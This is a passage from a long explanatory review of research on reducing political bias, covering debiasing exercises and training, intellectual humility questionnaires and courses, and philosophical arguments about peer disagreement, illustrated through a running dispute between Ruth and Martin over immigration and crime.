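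To correct a bias, people have to notice that it may be affecting the judgement they are making, want to remove it, and know in which direction and how far to move. Ferrari's account of bias correction covers the awareness and the motive. The hardest part is knowing how far to move. Martin, for example, gave a study on immigrants and crime very little weight because he distrusts academics. He then learns that people are too hard on unwelcome evidence. If the study was sound, he should have moved much further towards Ruth's view, but if it was poor, he was right the first time. He can't tell which from what he has learned, and if he goes back to the study to decide, he uses the same judgement he has just learned to doubt.

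Warnings seem to work best when they are about a particular influence that people can see and set aside. Ferrari cites a 1998 experiment by Richard Petty, Duane Wegener and Paul White in which people were more persuaded by a speaker they liked. When the researchers warned people that such feelings can sway opinions, the effect typically disappeared. A party label is also easy to see and set aside. Taber and Lodge gave their students only a general request to be fair, without identifying any influence, and the students still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger.

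Pronin has a more optimistic explanation for why warnings about bias have had only mixed success. She argues that many people understand what a bias does but not that it can work without their noticing, so they look for it, find nothing and make no correction. If she is right, teaching people about introspection might work where plain warnings fail. Her experiment with Kugler does not test this, because the students rated their own bias and the researchers did not check whether it had decreased.

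Looking harder for bias in one's own mind could make things worse. In a 2005 hiring study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people who were especially confident of their own objectivity were especially likely to discriminate against women who applied to be police chief. Pronin imagines a chief executive who has never hired a woman for a senior post and searches his mind for sexism. He finds only egalitarian motives, so he becomes more confident that he is unbiased, but his hiring doesn't improve.

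Research on prejudice offers some evidence that awareness can change behaviour. Pronin describes an experiment in which people with high levels of unconscious prejudice, after researchers made them aware of it, behaved with less prejudice than people whose levels had been low from the start. Because the experiment measured behaviour, it is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but it also suggests that people may overcorrect. In politics, a liberal who is anxious about her bias might give poor conservative studies more credit than they deserve. Exercises that teach a specific technique are partly meant to prevent this by giving people something definite to do.

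### Lessons that people apply to their opponents

Ruth sees Martin as someone who treats his view as the only truth and thinks people who disagree with him are ignorant, which matches the description of naive realism in the Israeli experiments. She could read that description, agree with every line and feel she finally understands what is wrong with him. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, a review of the research, Pronin concludes that people recognise bias in human judgement, and even overestimate it, except when the bias is their own. In Wang and Jeon's experiments, people who believed most strongly that bias is common also saw the largest difference between other people and themselves. If a course on bias mainly strengthens that general belief, its graduates may become more suspicious of everyone else.

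In DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot experiment, participants ignored a general warning about bias but used a partisan one to resist arguments that most economists accept.

Other evidence suggests that people who learn about bias also look for it in themselves. The blind spot vanished among readers of Pronin and Kugler's article, whereas it would have grown if they had applied the article mainly to other people. They were comparing themselves with classmates, though, not with political opponents, whom people judge much more harshly. The Israeli hawks also recognised the bias in themselves, even though the conflict gave each side strong reasons to see it in the other.

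Much may depend on who delivers the lesson. A researcher who describes a human tendency accuses nobody in particular. If Ruth used the same words, Martin would hear that she thinks his views come from bias. Pronin argues that people who have looked inward and found themselves fair react to this with anger, which makes the quarrel worse. In Vitriol and Moskowitz's experiments, people attacked the credibility of a computer test when its results labeled them biased, even though they had never met its creators. Martin has known Ruth's politics for years and already has reasons to think she is the biased one.

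## Exercises, training and changes in how the question is put

A warning about bias leaves people to work out whether they are biased and how far to correct for it, while an exercise gives them something to do with the evidence. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared such an exercise with a plain request for fairness. Charles Lord and Mark Lepper had run the death-penalty experiment with Lee Ross, and they now wanted to find a way to make people judge such evidence more evenly. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

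In an experiment by Lord and colleagues, people who considered the opposite result showed less bias than people who only tried to be fair. The same was true in a second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality. The researchers also tried materials that made the opposite possibility harder to overlook. The two experiments had 150 participants in total, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

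Participants were probably not just trying to please the researchers. If they had been, asking them to be unbiased should have worked at least as well as the exercise, because it makes the desired result more obvious.

### Why the exercise can work where the request fails

Taber and Lodge only asked people to be fair, whereas the exercise gets people to do something they would not otherwise do. Suppose a student who supports the death penalty dismisses an unwelcome study because crime in general might have been rising in those years. If she imagines the same study with the opposite result, she may notice that she would not have raised this objection, although it would have applied just as well.

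The exercise also gives a rough idea of how far to correct. Martin gave the study on immigrants and crime a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which moved him from 20% to 23%. He can ask what ratio he would have given it if it had found more crime among immigrants. If he would have given that result a ratio of 3, consistency suggests using 3 here too, which would put him at 43%.

He may have a good reason for the difference, since he thinks academics lean towards Ruth's side. The exercise can't show whether this justifies the whole gap between 1.2 and 3, but it makes him give a reason he can then examine.

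The wording of the question matters too. Helen reasoned correctly but still thought a favourable study much more likely to be sound than an unfavourable one. She would fail a test of whether she would have thought the opposite study equally good, but pass a test of whether it would have changed her view as much, because she gave both results the same weight. Some of the "bias" that Lord and colleagues removed may therefore have been reasonable suspicion of surprising results.

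People can also answer the question wrongly without meaning to. Lilley and Wheaton's participants overestimated how much they would respond to facts, so Martin may sincerely believe that he would have been just as hard on the opposite study.

Listing counterarguments also works outside politics. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against an anchoring number were less influenced by it. People usually have no attachment to an anchor, so this shows only that the exercise helps when the problem is which considerations come to mind. It may help less when people also want a particular answer.

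### Practice with feedback

In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that American intelligence analysts had discounted evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction because it contradicted their prevailing theory. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested training meant to reduce such errors, with funding from the US intelligence services' research agency.

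Two experiments in Pittsburgh each covered three biases. The first dealt with the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already thinks) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances). The second dealt with judging how probable something is by how typical it looks, assuming that other people think and feel as one does, and anchoring.

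In each experiment, some people watched a half-hour video that explained the biases and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. Others played a computer game for about an hour. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and cleared her of a crime, making decisions that tended to bring out the biases. After each level they learned how biased they had been and practised on new problems.

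| Training | Reduction in bias straight afterwards | Reduction in bias at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

*Changes in overall bias scores since before the training. The first experiment had 243 participants, of whom 196 completed the follow-up after eight weeks. The second had 238, of whom 192 completed it after twelve weeks.*

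The effects were large for a single session and lasted much longer than most experiments on bias can show. The effect on the bias blind spot held up best, with a d of 0.98 right after the first game and 0.89 eight weeks later. But people scored as unbiased on this measure if they rated themselves at least as prone to bias as their peers, and anyone who remembered the training knew that. The effect on confirmation bias, which people cannot remove by changing how they describe themselves, fell from 1.09 to 0.58.

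People who watched the video became better at recognising and naming biases than people who played the game. In the first experiment, they scored 69 out of 100 on a test of this skill right after training, against 59 for the players. Yet the players showed less bias. This is some of the best evidence that knowing about a bias and avoiding it are different skills. It does not prove that feedback reduced the players' bias, because the game also took twice as long as the video and taught some rules of logic and statistics.

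Morewedge and colleagues trained every participant, so some of the improvement may come from taking a similar test a second time. The first game taught only three of the six kinds of confirmation-bias problem on the test, but players improved as much on the other three (d = 0.79, against 0.78). The researchers see this as a sign that the training generalises, but getting better at such tests with practice would produce the same result.

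In a later experiment with an untrained comparison, Sellier et al. (2019) gave business students one of the games either before or after an unannounced case in one of their courses. Students who had already played made better decisions in the case, apparently because they looked less for support for their first idea.

None of these tests involved party politics. One type of problem that the game did not teach asked people to judge whether two things go together, much like the skin-cream table. Politics made no difference to people's answers on that table until Kahan and colleagues changed the subject to guns. Training could make partisans better reasoners without making them more even-handed, as numeracy did in Stagnaro and colleagues' sample.

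### Explaining how a policy works

Another approach aims to lower people's confidence. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people think they understand toilets and combination locks until they have to explain how these devices work. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues ran the same kind of test on six policies, including a flat tax, a higher retirement age and cap and trade (a market in permits to emit carbon).

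In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood the policies, then explained step by step how two of them work. After explaining, they rated their understanding lower, with the average falling from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale. Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, the average distance from the midpoint of the scale fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a possible 3.

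In a second experiment, with 112 people, those who listed reasons for their opinion did not become more moderate. In a third, 92 people decided what to do with a 20-cent bonus. Among those who started with the strongest opinions, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate the money to a campaign group than people who had listed reasons.

The idea is appealing because it doesn't require discussing bias, but the evidence was weak from the start. Opinions moved by 0.13 of a point. The paper reports a statistically significant difference between explaining and listing reasons in the second experiment, but the result narrowly misses the usual threshold (F = 3.90, with about 3.93 needed).

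Later, larger experiments have mostly failed to find this moderation. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again felt that they understood less after explaining, but their opinions were no more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, tested more controversial issues with 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that those who explained a policy held more extreme positions.

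Sources disagree about how well the finding has replicated. The entry in FORRT's replication atlas, an online catalogue of repeated studies, lists only these two papers, both as failures. Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, says that others have replicated the finding several times. But one of the successes he counts, *I know that I know nothing* (Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, 2018), mainly tested whether explaining policies would weaken people's prejudice against groups whose views they saw as different from their own. In samples of 296 and 492, explaining policies lowered people's sense of understanding but did not reliably weaken the prejudice.

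In the larger of those two samples, 41% of the people assigned to explain policies dropped out, compared with 25% of those assigned to list reasons. Those who stayed were probably more patient or better informed, so any difference between the groups is harder to interpret.

Steven Sloman, a member of the original team, has an explanation for the failures. According to Levy, he and a colleague, Vives, argue that explaining a policy moderates people's opinions of it only if those opinions rest on what the policy would achieve. In their own 2022 experiment, people became more moderate about cancelling student debt and capping the price of medicines, but not about background checks for gun buyers or stricter conditions for citizenship. They suggest that the original policies had become matters of party identity in the eight years before the replications. That is possible, but cap and trade already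 divided the parties sharply in 2013. Even if Sloman and Vives are right, the exercise would not help Ruth and Martin, because it fails on the kind of question they argue about.

Levy also doubts that the lowered confidence is an improvement. Most people who support vaccination rely on doctors and scientists, not on their own grasp of immunology. If they find they cannot explain how vaccines work, they learn nothing about whether vaccines work, so they have no reason to support vaccination less. So even when an exercise moderates people's views, this is poor evidence that they are reasoning better.

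### What a speaker can change

People who disagree with Martin usually can't get him to do exercises, but they can change how they speak to him. In two studies during the 2016 election, reported in *Overcoming the Objectivity Illusion*, Schwalbe, Ross and Cohen (2018) had partisans read a post by a political opponent. Some read a version in which the writer presented his views as his own, with phrases such as "I think". These readers saw the writer as less biased and were less closed-minded and less intransigent, a day later and a month later.

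This is probably because a flat assertion implies that anyone who disagrees has missed the facts, while "I think" allows that a reasonable person could disagree. Readers then have less need to defend themselves by finding fault with the writer. The material was as politically charged as any in this research. However, the source is a conference abstract that doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, and it would be surprising if a few words in one post still mattered a month later.

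*Mitigating Perceived Polarization by Acknowledging Subjectivity* (2025) supports the more modest part of the claim. Its 175 participants read online discussions of news stories, some on divisive topics, with and without phrases such as "I think". They found the discussions with these phrases less polarised and were more willing to join them. When they wrote their own comments, they tended to copy whichever style they had just read. Everyone saw both styles, so some may have guessed what the study was testing.

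Adding "I think" to a statement of fact may make it sound less factual. *Epistemic language in news headlines affects readers' perceptions of objectivity* reports that people thought a claim less objective and less likely to be true when a headline said that someone "believes" it instead of "knows" it, including in headlines about climate change. If Ruth says "I think immigrants commit less crime", Martin may be less annoyed but also more inclined to treat the crime rate as a matter of opinion. The phrase also doesn't make Ruth any less biased, since she can add it to a badly reasoned view as easily as to a good one.

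*Rejoining the Cult* (2025) describes two preregistered experiments on "blatant bias", meaning unconditional support for one's party. People who saw this bias from the opposing party were less likely to show it towards their own. Perhaps they didn't want to resemble their opponents, in which case they may have become more careful about what they said without judging their party any differently.

### Managing the feelings

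If people reject unwelcome facts because the facts upset them, learning to tolerate that feeling should help them accept the facts. Filip Kiil of Copenhagen Business School tested this in three surveys of more than 4,100 Danish voters (described in Petrova 2026, *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*). All the factual claims in the surveys were about immigration, such as its cost to the welfare system.

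In the first survey, people were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe a claim that suited their politics than one that did not. Those who said they usually accept unpleasant feelings instead of fighting them showed the same gap as everyone else.

In the second survey, half the participants listened to a recording that guided them through accepting unpleasant sensations. They then judged true claims that contradicted their views, all attributed to the national statistics office. The recording made people more accepting of their feelings but no more likely to believe the claims. In the third survey, people who habitually reinterpret upsetting situations to feel better had a slightly smaller partisan gap, although the theory predicts a larger one.

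These results are evidence against the idea that discomfort drives people to reject facts, at least for Danish voters and immigration. They are also consistent with much of the gap coming from prior beliefs, which a calmer mood would not change. Efforts to raise people's self-worth, so that they have less need for flattering conclusions, have an equally weak record. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues pooled several large experiments in 2021 and found no consistent effect on motivated reasoning.

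### Why some of these methods worked

The 1984 exercise and the training game both gave people something to compare their judgement with while they were still working on the problem. People who imagined the opposite result had a second verdict to compare with their first, and players who had just seen their scores had evidence of their own errors that introspection would not have given them. Paying people for accuracy or asking them to be fair strengthens their wish to be right but does not give them this comparison.

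Explaining a policy is an equally specific task, but it shows people only that they don't know how the policy works, and many never based their opinion on knowing that. The recording about feelings did not involve the evidence at all. Saying "I think" affects the listener's opinion of the speaker, much as judging oneself and others side by side made people more charitable to others.

Feedback is harder to give in politics than in a game because few political questions have an answer that both sides accept, but some tasks do allow it. A researcher could show a partisan how often he had misread tables that contradicted his views, or how many more ballots he had thrown out from the other side than from his own. Because the feedback would describe his own decisions, he would find it harder to believe that only his opponents were biased.

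Considering the opposite was the only one of these methods that made people judge evidence on a political question more evenly, and the researchers prompted them to do it. At home, Ruth would have to remember to do it herself, for the studies she likes as well as those she doesn't. She might remember when she dislikes a study, because she has heard that people are too hard on those, but when she likes one she would have no reason to question it.

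## Intellectual humility: questionnaires, correlations and courses

Someone with enough intellectual humility would consider the opposite without a researcher prompting her. Since the 2010s, psychologists have tried to measure this trait, test whether people who have more of it are less biased, and teach it.

### Measuring the trait

Krumrei-Mancuso (2025), in *Intellectual Humility*, counts more than a dozen measures of intellectual humility, and researchers mostly use self-report questionnaires. For the General Intellectual Humility Scale, which Mark Leary and colleagues published in 2017, people rate how well six statements describe them, such as "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be ..." The Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale, by Krumrei-Mancuso and a colleague, covers four aspects separately. One is keeping one's ego out of a disagreement,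 so people score lower if they agree that "When others disagree with my ideas, I feel like I'm being attacked." Alfano, Iurino and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, also distinguish four aspects, including how little people care about looking clever and how calmly they react when someone challenges what they know.

These questionnaires may not measure the same thing. Welker, Duong and colleagues (2023), in *The Online Educational Program ‘Perspectives’ Improves Affective Polarization*, gave thousands of people one or two statements from each of the first two scales, and the scores correlated at only 0.07. Scores based on so few statements are imprecise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Still, people can evidently admit that their beliefs may be wrong yet feel attacked when somebody says so.

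The statements are also about a person's beliefs in general, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the person is humble about any particular belief. In 2016 Rick Hoyle and colleagues published a way to measure humility about a specific view, and other researchers measure humility about politics as a whole. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* reports that scores on one questionnaire can hold steady for months. But according to Krumrei-Mancuso, a person's humility towards others can vary more between situations than average humility varies between people.

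PsyPost's *New psychology research highlights the positive role intellectual humility could play* describes an experiment similar to Ruth and Martin's quarrel. Participants rated whether immigrants are more likely to commit crimes, read a Factcheck.org article on the subject, and rated the claim again. The researchers had told some of them that they would later have to write a defence of their view. Within that group, people who were humbler about their political views were more open to changing their minds. Little and Nunnari's participants were more swayed by their assigned side when they knew it before reading, so humility may matter most when people are preparing to argue.

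### Can people rate their own humility?

A person who is blind to his own bias may also consider himself humble. *Contrasting self-report and consensus ratings of intellectual humility and arrogance* (Meagher, Latendresse and Rowatt, 2015) opens with Archbishop Peter Akinola, who once told a newspaper, "Many people say I embarrass them with my humility." A humble person, on the other hand, may give herself a low score out of modesty. In practice most people rate themselves highly. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, gave Leary's six statements to 274 Democrats and Republicans, whose average score was 3.95 out of 5.

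Meagher and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own intellectual humility with ratings by members of their group. Strangers who had just worked on some tasks together did not agree about who was humble, but students who had worked together on a course for months did. In both groups, people who called themselves intellectually humble tended to have an inflated view of themselves in general, even though seeing oneself accurately is supposed to be part of humility. The students whose classmates thought them humble did not show this tendency. Classmates' ratings may therefore be the better measure, although they may partly reflect how pleasant someone is to work with.

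Other checks have given mixed results. Alfano and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 to 0.47 between people's ratings of themselves and ratings by people who knew them, depending on the aspect of humility. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023) scored how humbly people spoke in real debates. Those scores had almost no correlation with the same people's questionnaire answers about themselves (-0.07 to 0.05). This is a serious failure for the questionnaires because, although one debate is a small sample of anyone's behaviour, a debate with someone who disagrees is where humility about politics should show.

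Humble people should also be good at telling when they are right and when they are guessing. Krumrei-Mancuso cites work by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which questionnaire scores did not predict this skill. But Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, found a link between the two when people judged news headlines, so the question is open.

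### Humility and political bias

In 2022, Shauna Bowes and colleagues published the best-known test of whether humbler people are less biased about politics. Bowes also summarised it for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The 975 participants, from two samples of the general public, completed three humility questionnaires. The researchers then used several measures of *myside bias*, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's own side.

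In one task, people rated equally strong arguments for and against political positions. In another, they read about a Democratic and a Republican candidate who had reversed their positions on an issue, and said whether each was guilty of "flip-flopping". *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias* (Dolan, 2022) describes a third, in which people awarded a $30,000 scholarship to either the president of the Young Republicans or the president of the Young Democrats. The student from the side opposed to the participant's always had better grades. People also chose which political articles to read.

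Humbler people judged the arguments and candidates more evenly, gave the scholarship to the better student more often, and chose more articles that contradicted their views. The link did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. It held among people with strong convictions, though the researchers did not recruit political extremists. Neither Dolan nor Bowes's summary gives the size of the correlations. With 975 people, a correlation of 0.07 can be statistically significant, so the link could be very weak.

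Hubeny and colleagues give a better idea of the size of the link. Their participants judged 80 true and false headlines, half flattering to Democrats and half to Republicans. The researchers had predicted that humbler people would be less inclined to believe headlines just because they suited their side. The correlation was -0.09, which could be due to chance. It strengthened to -0.17 when the researchers adjusted for party, an analysis they had not planned. A correlation of that size accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. When they included a second study, on COVID-19 vaccines, none of the 15 traits they had measured was robustly linked to myside bias.

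Research on a related trait suggests the same. *Actively open-minded thinking* is a readiness to look for evidence against one's own opinion and take it seriously. People who have more of it tend to resist most biases, but Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that it has mostly failed to predict myside bias. Intellectual humility is therefore probably linked only weakly to myside bias, if at all.

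The kind of task may explain why Bowes and colleagues found a clearer link. People who read about two candidates who have done the same thing can easily see that the fair answer is to rate them alike, but they can't even out their answers that way across 80 different headlines.

### Why raising humility might not lower bias

This is also one reason not to read the correlation as cause and effect. People who like to think of themselves as fair may agree with humble statements and also take care to rate both candidates alike. Causation could also run from fairness to humility, since a woman who notices that she often criticises her own party may conclude that she is humble. Bowes says the study cannot show that humility reduces bias, and that the connection between the two is unclear.

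Humility could lower measured bias by making people less certain of their views, without improving their reasoning. Helen, who thought it 90% likely that a policy worked, rated a favourable study 47 points more likely to be sound than an unfavourable one. If she had thought it only 60% likely, the gap would have been about 10 points by the same calculation, without her weighing evidence any differently. But humility is also linked to lower bias among people with strong convictions, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

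Even if humility reduces bias, a course could raise people's humility scores without making them humbler. A course that teaches people that their beliefs may be wrong will probably get them to agree with that statement on a questionnaire. Similarly, in the training experiments by Morewedge and colleagues, the people who were best at naming biases were not the ones who showed the least bias.

### The Perspectives course

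Perspectives is an online course of five to eight half-hour lessons about moral disagreement, how people think and how to handle conflict. Researchers have also separately tested two of its methods, explaining how something works and correcting false beliefs about political opponents. Welker and colleagues first compared users' answers before and after the course. Of the 35,209 people who enrolled, about 54% gave usable answers afterwards. General humility rose (d = 0.26), but people felt as attacked as before when someone disagreed with them (d = 0.01). Users of the newer version of the course felt very slightly more attacked.

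Liberals in this sample rated themselves humbler than conservatives did, but they also showed a bigger gap between their warmth towards their own side and towards the other. A group that rates itself humbler can therefore still dislike its opponents more.

The researchers then ran two randomised trials. The first involved 341 members of an association of government finance officers. Half took the course over eight weeks while the others waited. Humility rose among those who took the course (d = 0.37) and was still above its starting level eight weeks later (d = 0.36), while the waiting group did not change.

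The waiting group then took the course too, and their humility did not rise detectably. Only 53% of all participants finished the lessons, which may be part of the reason. The comparison between the groups after the first eight weeks is also shaky. In the course group, 110 of 177 people answered the survey, but only 43 of the 164 in the waiting group did, and those 43 were probably unusually conscientious.

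In the second trial, 775 college students in ten classes took the course either straight away or after a four-week wait. Humility rose by a d of 0.17 among those who took it and fell by 0.07 among those who waited, and there was no later follow-up. Dislike of the other side fell much more (d = 0.67, against 0.07 in the waiting group), though only 105 students answered the questions needed for that comparison. The researchers assigned whole classes to each group but seem to have analysed the 277 students in the humility comparison as if they were independent. Students in the same class have a good deal in common, so the result is less certain than the statistics suggest.

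All six researchers have ties to the Constructive Dialogue Institute, which made the course. Two are employees, two are former employees, one sits on its research advisory council, and one, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, is its co-founder and chairman. They disclose this and have published their data and code, so others can check the analysis. A trial by people with no stake in the course would provide stronger evidence, and it should also measure bias, because these trials measured only self-reported humility. Welker and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know whether the course makes people less inclined to favour evidence that confirms their views.

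### Knowledge tests and diaries

A much shorter method is to let people find out how little they know. In *Can reasoning make you humble?*, Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues had 260 volunteers complete Leary's questionnaire before and after some short knowledge tests, all in under five minutes. The average score rose from 4.10 to 4.18 out of 5. In a second study, 828 Italians took tests on topics that included climate change, abortion, a classic Italian novel and a disease of cats. Their questionnaire scores rose from 71.1 out of 100 two weeks before the tests to 72.2 afterward, an effect size (d) of about 0.07.

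Neither study had a comparison group that filled in the questionnaire twice without taking the tests, so the repetition alone could have caused a rise this small. The two-week gap made it harder for people to remember their first answers, but they took the tests just before the second questionnaire and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The rise also doesn't show that people became less sure of any particular belief, since failing a quiz about cats gives someone good reason to feel less knowledgeable but no new reason to doubt their opinion on abortion.

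According to Krumrei-Mancuso, some early attempts to show people their intellectual limits seem to have backfired by making them defensive. More recent work suggests that people accept their mistakes better if they can also affirm that making them is all right. Vitriol and Moskowitz found something similar when they reassured people about bias. The method with the most support is a diary in which people describe conflicts in the third person. In an experiment by Igor Grossmann and colleagues, people who kept such a diary for a month were humbler at the end. Hanel and colleagues had some people reflect on their own values before a debate, and those people then argued more humbly. This is better evidence than a higher score because it concerns how people behaved.

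### When humility seems the wrong response

Some critics doubt that more humility is always better, partly because they worry about false balance, or treating two claims as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. In *Intellectual Humility Without Open-Mindedness*, Peters, Turner and Battaly (2025) discuss a person faced with white supremacists or election deniers. If she keeps dwelling on the weaknesses in her own evidence, she may lose confidence in true beliefs when she most needs them.

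They reply that humility and open-mindedness are different. Humility means noticing one's intellectual limits and owning up to them, while open-mindedness means engaging with other people's ideas and being willing to change one's mind. Someone who knows that an election was fair can admit that she doesn't understand every step of the count and still refuse to reopen the question.

This fits badly with the questionnaires. One of Leary's statements is "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence", so a person who is humble in Peters and colleagues' sense could get a low score. The reply also covers only views that a person *knows* to be false. Ruth and Martin each feel sure they know which views are false, and a naive realist could take the reply as permission to stop listening.

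A more direct reply to the worry about false balance is that humble people do not seem to doubt everything equally. Prike and colleagues found that humbler people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, not just more suspicious of all headlines. In an experiment with 308 people, Montez and Harwood (2025, *Facilitating and Hindering Accurate Perceptions of Argument Strength*) found that humbler people were better at telling strong political arguments from weak ones. In the study by Hubeny and colleagues, however, the link between humility and telling true from false was only 0.10 and could have been chance.

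The other objection is that the powerful may ask for humility only from people with less power. *The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2021) quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, on enslaved people who believed that God required them to wear their chains with humility. Cardiff University's *A Careful Call for Humility* adds that such appeals to humility helped prolong injustice then and still can.

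Whitcomb and colleagues concede much of this. They say that when one side is plainly wrong, that side most needs humility, and the other side needs courage and self-respect more. But they also distinguish humility from servility, which means dwelling on one's limits too much or exaggerating them. On this account, a person who has learned to think herself inferior misjudges her limits, and humility would help her correct that.

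They also argue that humility can help people who are in the right. Their example is Daryl Davis, a black musician who has persuaded several Ku Klux Klan members to leave. He accepted that he could not change their minds overnight, so he invited them to eat and talk with him.

Servility can also score as humility on the questionnaires. In *Intellectual servility, structural influences, and multicultural perspectives*, McElroy-Heltzel and Battaly argue that people from marginalised groups may face pressure to exaggerate their limits, and they propose ways to measure this. On Leary's scale, a woman who doubts herself because others have always talked over her can give the same answers as a professor who has learned to check his work. A course that raised both their scores might harm her while helping him.

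## Philosophical arguments about how confident to be

Suppose Ruth has read all this research and accepts it. She still thinks it 80% likely that immigrants commit less crime than other residents, and Martin still thinks it 20% likely. She can't tell from the research whether she has misjudged this question, or how much to lower her confidence in case she has. *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (2014), by the philosopher David Christensen, opens with John Stuart Mill's complaint that people admit to being fallible in general but "few think it necessary to take any precautions against their own fallibility". Philosophers have argued about which precautions a reasonable person would take.

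### When an equal disagrees

Philosophical arguments about how confident to be usually start with cases far from politics. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is tired, drunk or unusually sure tonight. Christensen thinks they should treat the two answers as roughly equally likely. Each finds their own sum convincing, but both knew before the meal that this would happen in any dispute. Even so, they would have said then that neither was more likely to be wrong.

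He concludes that when people judge who has probably made the mistake, they should not rely on the reasoning in dispute. "It's $43, so she must be wrong" breaks this rule. People can still dismiss some answers. If the friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other person can keep his answer because he has checked it against the total. That check is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and he has no reason to think she made it.

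In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) calls this position the equal weight view and defends it with an example. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right each time, then after 100 disagreements she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that she was the better judge, without having checked a single result. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks she should have been only 50% sure each time.

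Kelly argues in *The epistemic significance of disagreement* (2005) that when two people reach different conclusions from the same evidence, the more reasonable one is typically the one whose conclusion the evidence supports. Philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two, and Kelly imagines a world with exactly the same arguments where everybody happens to favour one box. He thinks a student in that world should be no more confident in taking one box than a student in ours, because the number of people who hold a view adds nothing to the arguments for it. His position also fits the admiration people have for those who opposed slavery when most of their neighbours accepted it.

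In reply, Christensen adds 17 expert mental calculators to the dinner, all of whom get $45. On Kelly's view, the person who got $43 could ignore them as long as he was right, which seems plainly unreasonable. Christensen also describes a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such sums wrong. She ought to have someone check the dose, even if she is one of the other 1%, because she can't tell that she is.

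The doctor's case is closer to Ruth's because it involves evidence about the doctor's own reliability and nobody else's opinion. Research on bias gives Ruth the same sort of evidence, but it is much weaker than the doctor's. The 9-point gap in how accurately people read welcome and unwelcome tables is a reason for Ruth to check her reasoning and lower her confidence a little.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, argues that what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people make of it. He objects that, on the equal weight view, people can reach a reasonable opinion just by averaging unreasonable ones. Suppose the evidence makes a claim only 20% likely, but two careless people put it at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, they end up at 80%, which is reasonable on the equal weight view. Kelly seems right that being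 reasonable takes more than averaging opinions. His position gives Ruth little practical help, though, because whether she is reasonable depends on whether she weighed the evidence well, and that is what she and Martin disagree about.

The argument also applies to itself, since many able philosophers reject each position. Kelly wrote that he found this unsettling but had no good reason to doubt his thesis because of it. Christensen accepted that he should become less confident of his own thesis if half of his equally qualified readers remained unconvinced and he had no independent reason to think the mistake was theirs.

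### Whether opponents count as equals

The equal weight view seems to put both Ruth and Martin at 50%, and to leave most people undecided about most of politics. Elga denies this, because he thinks political opponents seldom count each other as equals. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion and asks how likely Beth is to judge the question well. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights matter much in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of this, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Beth may be just as clever, honest and well informed, but Ann does not consider her an equal on this question and so can keep her own view.

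This sounds much like the third tenet of naive realism, that anyone who remains unpersuaded is uninformed, irrational or biased. Ann concludes that Beth judges these matters badly because Beth disagrees with her about several of them. But Ann doesn't have to think Beth is irrational or biased, and she can accept that Beth has the same grounds for discounting her, which a naive realist would find hard to accept. Still, a naive realist could use the argument to justify ignoring opponents.

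Elga considers a similar objection, that Ann should treat abortion and the related questions as one large question and set aside her views on all of it. He answers that if she sets aside that much of her outlook, she has no definite opinion left of Beth's judgement. He compares this to asking what someone thinks of Jennifer Lopez, setting aside that the Earth exists. The equal weight view therefore doesn't determine how confident Ann should be about the larger question. But this is a weak defence of her confidence, because if she has no independent opinion about which of them judges better, she has no independent reason to favour herself.

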